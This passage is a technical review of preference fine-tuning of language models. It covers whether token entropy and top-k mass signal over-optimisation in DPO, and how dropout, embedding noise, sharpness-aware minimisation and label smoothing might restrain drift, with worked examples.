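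By contrast, models with higher likelihoods scored better on factual recall, which was tested with Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two collections of short factual questions. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer, so it penalises full sentences. For a question about where Dakar is, "Senegal" scored 100%, while a correct sentence that named Senegal scored 8.7%. When GPT-4o judged correctness on Natural Questions instead, scores were higher but the trend was similar, so brevity is probably not the whole explanation.

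Shi and colleagues also ran DPO with three values of $\beta$ and four weights $\lambda$ on the NLL term. Where changing $\lambda$ barely altered the likelihood of the preferred responses, it barely altered the win probability either. They conclude that developers can use the term to control likelihood, but can also push likelihood too high with it.

The experimenters attribute the middling optimum to diversity. Models with lower likelihoods used a wider range of phrases across prompts, measured by counting distinct sequences of one to five words. Early in training, this variety grew along with the win probability, but it kept growing after the win probability started to fall, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop. They therefore measured entropy over the ten most likely next tokens, as a substitute that takes less compute than sampling several answers to each prompt.

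### Entropy that rises and then falls

In the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback, top-10 entropy rose at first while the preferred responses became less likely. Later it began to fall, often at about the same time as the win probability. Shi and colleagues infer that the preferred tokens start out much more likely than the alternatives, lose that advantage, and then become less likely than the alternatives. The table gives a worked example of this sequence for one position where the top ten tokens hold all the probability.

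| Stage | Preferred token | Rival token | Each of eight others | Top-10 entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.66 |
| Rival draws level | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 1.95 |
| Rival leads | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 1.66 |
| Rival dominates | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 1.25 |

Entropy peaks when the rival token becomes as probable as the preferred one. In this account, a fall after the peak means the model is starting to over-prioritise the rival, giving it far more probability than its suitability warrants. But the fall is a problem only if the rival is a worse choice. If the preferred token is "large" and the rival is "big", the same four rows show a harmless change of wording.

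The first and third rows have the same entropy, although the preferred token is five times as likely as the rival in the first and only a fifth as likely in the third. The developer therefore needs the whole curve, because a single reading can't show whether a model has barely started training or has passed the peak.

Real curves average over many positions, and the preferred token may stop being the most likely one at different times at different positions, or never. Shi and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They infer it from falling likelihood and falling entropy, but the squeezing effect could also lower entropy by raising the probability of tokens that were already the most likely. An average can also hide large changes at a few positions, which is why *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* examines how changes in likelihood are distributed over a response's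 tokens.

### Top-10 mass that falls while entropy rises

In the hinge runs on UltraFeedback, by contrast, top-10 entropy kept rising, so the model did not seem to be over-prioritising any token, yet the win probability could still decline. Meanwhile, the top-10 mass fell, so tokens outside the top ten were gaining probability.

Suppose ten tokens have a probability of 0.05 each, and 500 others have 0.001 each. The top-10 mass is only 0.5, but when the top ten probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, each becomes 0.1 and their entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten tokens.

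Whether the developer rescales the probabilities makes a difference here. If $m$ is the top-k mass and $H$ is the rescaled entropy, the same sum over the original probabilities gives

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i = mH + m\log_2\frac{1}{m}$$

In the example this is 2.16 bits, so a loss of mass would look like a fall in entropy. Shi and colleagues describe the ten probabilities as a distribution, which suggests that they rescaled them, but they do not say so. *LP-SFT* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, states that it rescales the probabilities in its window of 30 tokens. Its entropy values would still not be comparable with those of Shi and colleagues, because the maximum for 30 tokens is higher, at 4.91 bits.

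Shi and colleagues suggest that a fall in top-10 mass makes outputs more random and can cause code-switching, in which the model mixes languages. The size of this effect depends on how the developer samples from the model. The paper's win probabilities come from sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them, and a top-p threshold of 0.75, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach 75%. In the example with 500 unlikely tokens, squaring alone raises the top ten's share from 50% to 98%. With both settings, the chance of sampling a token outside the top ten is zero or about 1%, depending on which is applied first. The chance would be higher if the tail had fewer, likelier tokens. So the falling mass may partly be a symptom of other deterioration in the model, and not the direct cause of its worse answers.

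The evidence for the mass signal is also limited. Top-10 mass fell in the hinge runs with the 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, but Shi and colleagues saw no fall when they trained the same model with IPO and an NLL term, or when they trained either model on the private dataset, even with the hinge loss. They suggest that the losses regularise the model differently. Their hinge runs also used averaged log-probabilities and an extra term, so it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered.

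### The same entropy for a right and a wrong answer

Neither signal depends on which tokens are correct. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is" and gives one token a probability of 0.91 and nine others 0.01 each. The top-10 entropy is

$$-0.91\log_2 0.91 - 9 \times 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives one token a probability of 0.91 and nine others 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.72 bits and the top-10 mass is 1, whether the favoured token is "Canberra" or it is "Sydney" and "Canberra" is one of the nine. But the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer is 0.09 nats if the model favours "Canberra" and 4.6 nats if it favours "Sydney". A developer who has a trusted answer can therefore detect the error from that answer's likelihood, but not from entropy or top-k mass.

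Token entropy is sometimes higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it can help detect errors. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how well it separates a model's wrong answers from its right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy scored 0.72 on grade-school maths problems. It scored only 0.52, barely better than chance, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and where a model is likely to be confidently wrong.

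*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a DPO experiment in which lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.05, which allows more drift from the reference model, made the model more confident in the first token of its answers. Over 22,267 queries, confident errors rose from 1,595 to 1,701. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.370 to 0.389. The change is small, about one extra confident error per 210 queries, but it shows how preference training can make a distribution more peaked without making the favoured answers more accurate.

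### How reliable are the signals?

The abstract in the 2025 programme of ICML, a machine learning conference, still describes the two indicators as "reliable signs of declining performance". Shi and colleagues have decent evidence that top-10 entropy and win probability tend to move together. On the private dataset, the larger model's entropy dropped clearly after 500 steps in some DPO and IPO runs, and its win probability fell too. On the same data, the smaller model's runs with very low entropy did badly, and win probability improved when entropy rose again.

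That last result is a problem for using the signal to decide when to stop, because a developer who stopped at the first downturn would have missed the recovery. Shi and colleagues write that turning points "often coincide", but they don't report how often, how far apart the points are otherwise, or how many downturns were false alarms. With 433 prompts, the standard error of a win probability can be as high as 2.4 percentage points, so small turns in the curve may be noise. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces this noise in comparisons within a run but does not remove it.

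The evidence is also correlational. Entropy, likelihood, the margin and the win probability all change as the model drifts from its reference, and the learning rate also changes on a schedule, so two curves can turn together even if neither influences the other. To show that falling entropy lowers the win probability, an experimenter would have to keep entropy from falling, leave the rest of the training unchanged, and check whether the win probability still fell.

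The signals also come without a threshold. Their scale is uncertain because the paper's formula and its footnote disagree about the maximum. A reading of 0.5 would be half the maximum under the footnote but 15% of it under the formula. There is also little reason to expect a universal threshold. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's median per-token entropy was 0.03 bits on its own chat answers and 2.5 bits on ordinary web pages. A developer who switched from one kind of text to the other could mistake the difference for an effect of training.

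Shi and colleagues tested only two models from one family, but they expect others to behave similarly because most language models share the same basic architecture. Later measurements give some reason to doubt this. When Liu drew ten answers to each TruthfulQA question, all ten were effectively the same on 28.5% of questions for an instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 5.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. These models differ in size and training as well as family, so a shared architecture does not guarantee a similar output distribution. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which computed entropy over the whole vocabulary, also found that differences between supervised training methods were modest and varied with the model and benchmark.

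### Later evidence from preference training

Later work confirms that DPO can peak and then get worse. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply for every base model tested. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), a Llama-3-8B model trained to summarise Reddit posts was already losing to its starting point in the second epoch. Both studies trained for longer than the single epoch Shi and colleagues used. They are evidence that training needs a stopping signal, but not that entropy should be that signal.

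The usual alternative is to stop when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest, but the first of those experiments found that this selected a suboptimal checkpoint. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows why this can happen with a small example of three possible responses. One model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, and another gives them 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first model has the better DPO loss, 0.59 against 0.64, but a slightly lower win rate, 0.69 against 0.70, and it has drifted further from the starting model. Entropy over the three whole responses is 1.24 bits for the first model and 1.06 for the second, so a developer who treated low entropy as the danger sign would also reject the better model.

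Liu provides the closest independent measurement of top-10 entropy, calculated from rescaled probabilities, in preference training. In Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, this entropy fell from 1.70 bits in the base model to 1.52 after SFT and 1.12 after DPO. The measurements come only from the end of each stage, so entropy may have risen during DPO before falling. Still, a published DPO model can finish with about a quarter less entropy than it had before DPO. If this is normal, low entropy compared with the start of training is not enough to diagnose over-optimisation.

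Liu also gives a reason not to equate token entropy with variety in answers. After DPO, Zephyr still had 66% of the base model's token entropy, but the share of questions on which all ten sampled answers agreed had risen from 0% to 4%. Token entropy can stay fairly high when a model repeats the same answer in different words. The effect is small in Zephyr and smaller in Tulu 3, where the share was 0.5% after a different combination of preference training and reinforcement learning. These results also need replication because they come from a single independent researcher.

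Some researchers consider a fall in entropy harmless or even desirable. *What Is Missing* (2026), which used DPO to compare ways of rating responses, says it may mean that the model has become more confident at its task. It adds that only comparing answers on a test set can show whether the lower entropy is beneficial.

Other studies look for lost probability by scoring whole responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt and found that it gradually fell under DPO. Other responses must therefore have gained probability, but the decline reveals little about their quality, because the two recorded responses hold only a tiny share of the probability when answers are long. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses a more informative check, scoring fixed groups of responses, including unrelated ones, under both the reference model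 and the trained model. If the unrelated responses also become much less likely, the margin has probably grown because training suppressed responses in general. This check takes more preparation than top-k mass because someone has to choose the responses, but it can identify which kinds of text have lost probability.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied entropy far more in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers than in DPO. Much of this work uses GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. *STARE* (2026) reports that entropy often falls rapidly in this training and that the link between this fall and performance is well established, but that its token-level causes remain poorly understood. The comparison with DPO has limits because DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't involve searching for solutions.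 A model in reinforcement learning has to keep trying varied solutions to find ones that earn a reward, so losing entropy can halt its progress.

The strongest evidence for an entropy warning comes from *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026). The researchers gave a Qwen model 5.8 epochs of SFT and then trained it with GRPO. Between steps 50 and 200, what they call worst-token entropy fell by 62%, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 52.7% to 17.6%. They recommend checking entropy before reinforcement learning and again early in it, because a single early reading can be misleading.

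*CE-GPPO* (2025) reports that the performance of a 1.5-billion-parameter model also fell quickly once entropy went below a certain level. With a 7-billion-parameter model, rising entropy brought no clear gain, and the best run kept it fairly stable. *DCPO* (2025) found that low entropy ended exploration too early and that high or erratic entropy made training unstable.

Lower entropy does not always mean worse performance. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a model that learned to reason in several languages settled at a lower entropy than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and performed better. *PaperGuide* (2026) trained models to search and read scientific papers and concluded that the assumed link between entropy and performance did not apply to that task. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) lists several studies in which training a model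 simply to reduce its entropy was useful. Making a model more certain of its most likely answers can help when those answers are mostly right.

Measurement errors can also create a false alarm. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the entropy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed as it was trained to operate simulated apps. After the researchers fixed numerical problems in the software, entropy rose rapidly under the same algorithm. They suspect that some collapses in earlier papers were artefacts of numerical precision. Keeping the precision and software constant during DPO therefore helps developers avoid mistaking a numerical change for an effect of training.

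### Early stopping and adaptive regularisation

Shi and colleagues make two practical suggestions. The first is early stopping, in which the developer monitors entropy and top-k mass during training and ends the run once entropy falls below a threshold. Monitoring takes little extra compute because the model already computes the next-token distribution, whereas estimating a win probability requires hundreds of full answers and a judge to compare them.

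However, a fixed threshold suits the entropy signal poorly, because the proposed warning is a change from rising to falling entropy. In the four-row example, entropy starts at 1.66 bits, so a threshold of 1.8 bits would stop training before the first step. A threshold of 1.5 bits would stop it only after the preferred token's probability had fallen from 0.70 to below 0.14. A rule based on the peak would avoid both problems. For example, the developer could stop after three successive falls and return to the checkpoint with the highest entropy. With a check every 50 steps, this would take 150 extra steps, or about 8% of a pass through UltraFeedback. But the rule would have ended the run on the private dataset in which entropy and win probability later recovered.

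A fair test would fix such a rule on one set of runs, use it to choose checkpoints in others, and compare those checkpoints with ones chosen using a small set of judged answers or a fixed number of steps. Shi and colleagues report no such test.

Their second suggestion is to replace the fixed NLL weight with the adaptive regulariser. Early stopping ends all learning as soon as the average looks bad, even if the model is still improving on most prompts. A regulariser could let the run continue while counteracting the change. They caution that some tasks, such as picking a random number, need a broad distribution. They did not specify how strongly the dropout, noise or explicit penalty should respond to a given reading, and they tested neither suggestion.

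## Do dropout and noise keep a model from over-prioritising tokens?

Shi and colleagues proposed dropout or noise to stop a model from over-prioritising tokens, but did not say where in the network to add them. No known experiment compares DPO with and without dropout, or uses an entropy signal to switch noise on. The case for the idea therefore rests on theory, other kinds of training, and related methods that perturb the weights or the preference labels.

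### A penalty that fades with confidence

During training, dropout sets each value in a layer to zero with probability $\delta$ and multiplies it by $1/(1-\delta)$ otherwise. With $\delta = 0.1$, a value of 2 becomes 0 in a tenth of passes and 2.22 in the rest, so its average is still 2. Each pass zeroes a new random set of values, and dropout is turned off after training. Since any value may be missing, the network learns not to depend too heavily on a single one.

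Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out what this amounts to in generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. A logistic model computes one logit $z = \sum_j x_j\theta_j$ from features $x_j$ and weights $\theta_j$, and predicts an outcome with probability $p = \sigma(z)$. Its loss is $\log(1+e^z) - yz$, where $y$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not. Dropping features adds noise to $z$ without changing its average, so the second part of the loss stays the same on average. But the first part curves upwards, so noise raises it:

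$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss with dropout}] \approx \text{loss} + \frac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j x_j^2\theta_j^2$$

The extra term is a quadratic penalty on the weights whose size depends on the data. A feature adds nothing to the penalty on examples where it is absent ($x_j = 0$), so a rare but informative feature can have a large weight without adding much to the total penalty. Wager and colleagues simulated a task with 50 rare informative features and 1,000 useless ones. On test examples that contained an informative feature, dropout reached 73% accuracy, against 66% for an ordinary quadratic penalty. Over all test examples, the gap was only two points.

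The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the dropout penalty a poor restraint on overconfidence. Suppose many features contribute equally and training scales up all their weights together. The penalty is then proportional to $p(1-p)z^2$, which rises from 0.20 at $p = 0.73$ to a peak of 0.44 at $p = 0.92$, then falls to 0.21 at $p = 0.99$. Past the peak, the model can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Wager and colleagues note that dropout generally favours confident predictions, although their approximation understates the true penalty when predictions are very confident.

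Even at a fixed rate, dropout is adaptive in a sense, because its penalty changes with the state of the model. But in this simple case the penalty is weakest when one outcome has nearly all the probability, which is when a developer worried about over-prioritised tokens would want it to be strongest. The penalty also doesn't depend on the labels, so it treats justified and unjustified confidence alike.

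### From a linear model to a transformer

The last layer of a language model is itself a linear model, with one logit for each token in the vocabulary. If the earlier layers stay fixed and noise of variance $s^2$ enters each logit independently, the same expansion gives an average increase in a token's negative log-likelihood of

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{s^2}{2}\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

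The bracketed term is 0.9 for ten equally likely tokens and 0.17 when one token has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. The noise penalty is therefore about five times as large for the broad distribution as for the peaked one, so training on negative log-likelihood would favour the peaked one. But the network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights that transmit the noise, and smaller weights tend to give flatter distributions. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

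The formula does not fit the rest of the network, because a mask in an early layer passes through attention and other nonlinear steps, and the network can change its features to compensate. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) cites results for networks with one hidden layer, where dropout acts as a penalty on the nuclear norm of the weights (the sum of a matrix's singular values). *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) links dropout more generally to the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. Neither result predicts whether dropout raises a transformer's token entropy.

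In DPO, logit noise lowers the average log-probability of both responses, but the loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The term above therefore favours peaked distributions along the preferred response and flat ones along the rejected response. The flattening might counteract some squeezing. However, the penalty no longer works independently of the labels, as it did in the linear model, because its direction now depends on which response the tokens belong to.

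Dropout can also make a model look more varied during training than it will be in use. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under one dropout mask, and 0.1 and 0.9 under another. The average of the two distributions is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each distribution has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. With dropout turned off, the model produces a single distribution, which may be narrower than that average.

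### Random masks and the margin

At the first step of DPO, the trained model and its reference are identical, so the margin should be zero for every pair, but dropout adds random noise to it. If the dropout masks shift each token's log-probability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently across tokens, the standard deviation of the sum over a 200-token response is 1.4. For the difference between two such responses, it is 2.0, rising to 2.8 if the reference model has its own random masks.

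With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 2 moves the weight on the pair's gradient from 0.050 to about 0.045 or 0.055, which is tolerable. The effect is greater with larger values of $\beta$, longer responses, or masks that disturb many tokens in the same direction. Averaging over four masks would halve the error, but it would take four passes for each response.

Dropout may also introduce a systematic error. If it lowers each token's log-probability by 0.02 on average, a 300-token preferred response loses 6 and a 200-token rejected response loses 4, so the margin starts at −2. Using dropout in the reference model too would cancel this bias at the start of training but add more random noise. Using the same masks in both models would cancel both the bias and the noise at the first step, but not once the models' weights differ.

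Implementation studies of reinforcement learning usually turn dropout off. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists this among more than 20 details used to reproduce OpenAI's early summarisation work. The algorithm used there, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. The ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update, but dropout's random masks change it and also make the KL penalty unreliable. *Tulu 3* (2024) adds that if the probabilities differ greatly, PPO could clip every ratio and leave no gradient. *VinePPO* (2024) also disables dropout to keep log-probabilities consistent between passes.

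DPO does not clip ratios, so only the part of this argument about the reference model applies to it. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation says that TRL, a widely used open-source training library, still disables dropout by default in both the trained model and the reference model. EasyDeL, another library, has the same default, with deterministic behaviour as the stated reason. These defaults show what developers consider safe, but they are not evidence that dropout makes DPO models worse.

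The nearest evidence on accuracy comes from pretraining. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained for one pass through the data did better on language-modelling loss, a grammar test and a question-answering task when trained without dropout. The conclusion held even when dropout was used only early in training. The result may not transfer to preference training, which also often lasts one pass but uses far less data, making overfitting a greater risk. The same paper describes a trend towards leaving dropout out of large-scale pretraining. Adding dropout when fine-tuning such a model would introduce a disturbance that the network was not trained with.

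### Dropout in LoRA adapters

Many developers train only a small adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$. Adapter dropout usually masks only the input to this added branch:

$$h = W_0x + BA\,\mathrm{dropout}(x)$$

This removes much of the difficulty with the margin. The usual practice is to initialise $B$ to zero, so the added branch contributes nothing at first and the masks have no effect. The trained model then matches its reference exactly at the first step, whatever the dropout rate. As the adapter grows, so does the noise, whose variance at the output of the layer is

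$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j x_j^2\,\|(BA)_j\|^2$$

where $(BA)_j$ is column $j$ of the product. The noise thus depends on how far training has moved the weights, whereas dropout in the full model disturbs everything the model learned in pretraining. This makes adapter dropout the more natural candidate for restraining drift. It still perturbs every token's logits through the same layers, with no preference for the over-prioritised ones.

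In TRL, the trainer can switch off the adapter to compute the reference log-probabilities, so adapter dropout need not affect them. Hugging Face does not specify whether TRL's default also switches off dropout inside the adapter. A developer can check by scoring the same response twice in training mode and seeing whether the scores differ. This check works only after some training, because a new adapter gives identical scores whether or not dropout is on.

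Restricting the update can help without any randomness. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) restricts DPO to rotating and rescaling the model's weight vectors, which preserves the angles between them. With Mistral-7B, this raised the length-weighted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.2% under ordinary DPO to 13.0%, while the average answer became 23% shorter. Output diversity rose by an average of six points. A low-rank baseline had a win rate of 10.0%, nearly the same as ordinary DPO, with answers 27% shorter. Some of the regularisation a developer hopes for from adapter dropout may therefore come from the adapter's limited capacity.

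### Noise in the embeddings

The best-known noise method for fine-tuning acts on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. In NEFTune, the developer adds a random vector to them during training:

$$X' = X + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{nd}}\,\xi, \qquad \xi_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-1, 1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sequence, $d$ is the length of each embedding, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise. The noise over the whole sequence has a length of about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.9 for $\alpha = 5$. The noise on each token has a length of about 0.20 in a sequence of 200 tokens and 0.10 in one of 800.

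*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to supervised training of LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written answers. The win rate on the original AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, rose from 29.79% to 64.69%. With three other training datasets, it rose by 7.5 to 9.3 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

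The noisy models also wrote longer answers, which automatic judges tend to favour. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that length alone cannot explain the gain. They may be right, but the headline score was not corrected for length, so we cannot tell from it how much of the 35-point increase came from better content. The gain was much smaller when they trained adapters on a model compressed to 4-bit precision. With ChatGPT as the judge, the score on Alpaca rose from 26.7% to 31.4% at $\alpha = 5$, but only to 28.6% at $\alpha = 10$.

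Their explanation is that noise stops the model from memorising the exact wording of the training answers. As evidence, they report that the model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. Its answers to training prompts also shared fewer words and phrases with the recorded ones. These results resemble what Shi and colleagues want, but they don't measure entropy. A model can give the recorded token less probability either by spreading that probability over many alternatives or by moving it all to one other token.

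Embedding noise adds almost no computation. In DPO, however, it would make the margin noisy again, because the trainer processes the two responses as separate sequences and would normally add different noise to each copy of the prompt. TRL's DPO trainer has a NEFTune setting, which is off by default. The noise also disturbs the input tokens in the same way whether or not the model's next prediction is overconfident.

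### Perturbing the weights on purpose

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces random noise with the disturbance that does the most damage. At each step it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

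Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards regions where small changes in the weights barely alter the loss. Full SAM needs two forward and backward passes per step, which nearly doubles the training time. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* describes logits-SAM, a variant that perturbs only the output layer and adds 2–3% to the training time.

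The paper's theory uses a simplified model with fixed features, as does the one-token analysis of squeezing. In a direction of logit space with curvature $\lambda$, errors from the downward push grow at rate $\lambda$ under ordinary training and at rate $\lambda - c\lambda^2$ under SAM, where $c$ is a positive constant. With $c = 0.2$, SAM reduces the growth rate by 10% where the curvature is 0.5 and by 2% where it is 0.1. The researchers prove that, for small steps, the most likely competing token gains less probability under SAM than under ordinary training.

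SAM is therefore the only method here with a theoretical link to over-prioritised tokens, but its correction weakens once a token dominates. With two tokens, the curvature is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 at an even split and 0.02 when one token has a probability of 0.99. SAM might slow the move towards a peaked distribution, but it can do little to reverse it.

The researchers tracked this in GPT-2 on a question-answering preference dataset and in Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries. SAM raised the probability of preferred responses, slowed the fall of rejected ones, and kept the model's most confident responses from becoming more likely. The last result is the closest to evidence that SAM limits over-prioritisation, but the paper's main results do not include token entropy. A flatter loss also does not imply a broader distribution, because the total curvature of ordinary negative log-likelihood in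 logit space is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is zero when one token has all the probability.

Quality improves, but the gain depends on the size of the perturbation. The table gives Pythia-2.8B's win rate (%) against its SFT starting point, as judged by GPT-5-mini.

| Perturbation $\rho$ | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 70.5 | 84.2 |
| 0.00001 | 69.5 | 87.8 |
| 0.0001 | 72.3 | 89.6 |
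| 0.001 | 68.5 | 84.3 |
| 0.01 | 65.5 | 81.6 |

On dialogue, only one of the four settings beat ordinary DPO by this measure, though three did when compared against human-preferred responses. The researchers tuned $\rho$ but kept the other settings at recommended values, which gives logits-SAM some advantage. With Mistral-7B, logits-SAM raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 19.0% to 23.1%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected gain was less than a point.

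They also repeated the safety experiment in which DPO had made Gemma-2B-IT refuse fewer unsafe requests. On held-out prompts, the refusal rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% with logits-SAM. These percentages would be consistent with a test set of 65 prompts, in which case logits-SAM led to three more refusals than DPO. When the data was filtered by CHES score, the refusal rate was 78.5% without logits-SAM and 87.7% with it, which is stronger evidence that the method helps.

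### Smoothing the preference labels

Noise can also enter through the labels, in the form of an assumption that annotators sometimes mark the wrong response as preferred. Conservative DPO, whose loss appears in *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), supposes that a share $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong and mixes the loss for the recorded preference with the loss for its reverse. With $u = \beta\Delta$, the loss on one pair is

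$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(u) - (1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero at

$$u^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The loss is convex, so this is its only minimum. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal margin is 22, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 46. Ordinary DPO sets $\varepsilon = 0$, which makes the ideal margin infinite. Label smoothing thus gives DPO a finite ideal margin, much as the squared loss does for IPO.

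Robust DPO starts from the same assumption but has the opposite effect on large margins. It subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it, so that the random label errors cancel on average over many pairs. In the form given by Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

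This loss has a negative slope at every margin, so a pair that appears with only one label has no finite optimum. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes $u$ upwards when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Value of $u$ | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 |

At $u = 4.6$, robust DPO still pushes the margin up more than 13 times as hard as DPO does, while conservative DPO pushes it down. TRL uses the same label-smoothing setting for both, with a default of zero. A developer who raises it hoping to limit drift therefore needs to choose conservative DPO rather than robust DPO.

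Conservative DPO adds no random noise to the gradient and almost no computation. Its drawback is that it treats every label as equally doubtful. Even when a label is certainly right, the loss limits the margin, and once the margin passes its target, the loss pushes the preferred response's probability down and the rejected response's probability up. The loss also sets a target only for the margin, not for token entropy or the preferred response's probability. Squeezing can still happen before the margin reaches its target, though the gradient that causes it falls to zero there.

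A different technique, smoothing the target tokens, trains the model to give most of the probability to the recorded token and a little to every other token. This directly favours a broader distribution, but it gives unsuitable tokens the same small share as good alternatives.

### Switching noise on with an entropy signal

A simple version of the proposal could use LoRA adapters with a dropout rate that starts at zero. Every 50 steps, the developer would switch the model to evaluation mode, which turns dropout off, and measure top-10 entropy on a fixed set of texts. If entropy fell three times in a row, the developer would raise the dropout rate to 0.05, then return it to zero once entropy had recovered. If dropout were left on during measurement, it could change the entropy reading before the model had learned anything.

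The adaptive rule's weak point is its assumption that dropout will make entropy recover. If dropout lowers entropy instead, the rule will keep triggering more of it, and a version that also raised the rate each time entropy fell further would make the problem worse. The developer would first need to find out whether dropout raises or lowers entropy, using runs at several fixed rates and with several random seeds. Those runs would also serve as controls for testing whether the entropy signal offers any benefit over constant dropout at 0.05.

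The developer could instead add noise only to the logits of tokens whose probability has risen far above its value in the reference model. This would leave most predictions alone, but it would not reliably lower an over-prioritised token's probability. Noise of variance $s^2$ in one token's logit lowers the average log-probability of the response by $\frac{1}{2}s^2p(1-p)$ at that position, where $p$ is the token's probability. This loss is greatest at $p = 0.5$, so if the token already has a probability of 0.9, training on a preferred response can reduce the loss by raising that probability further. Zero-mean noise does not inherently favour a broader distribution, so a developer who wants one has to build that preference into the objective.

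## What does an entropy bonus in the preference loss change?

The objective behind DPO already favours a broad distribution, because its KL penalty contains an entropy term. Two papers give that term its own weight. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises the weight to make answers more varied, while *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) lowers it to make answers more accurate. Their respective methods, Soft Preference Learning (SPL) and H-DPO, use the same loss in different notation.

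### Two parts of the KL penalty

Writing out the logarithm in the KL divergence splits it in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\pi(y \mid x)$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is high when the model writes responses that are improbable under the reference model. A KL penalty therefore rewards variety and also keeps responses close to what the reference model would write. In the usual RLHF objective both parts have the weight $\beta$. SPL gives the entropy a weight of its own, $\alpha$:

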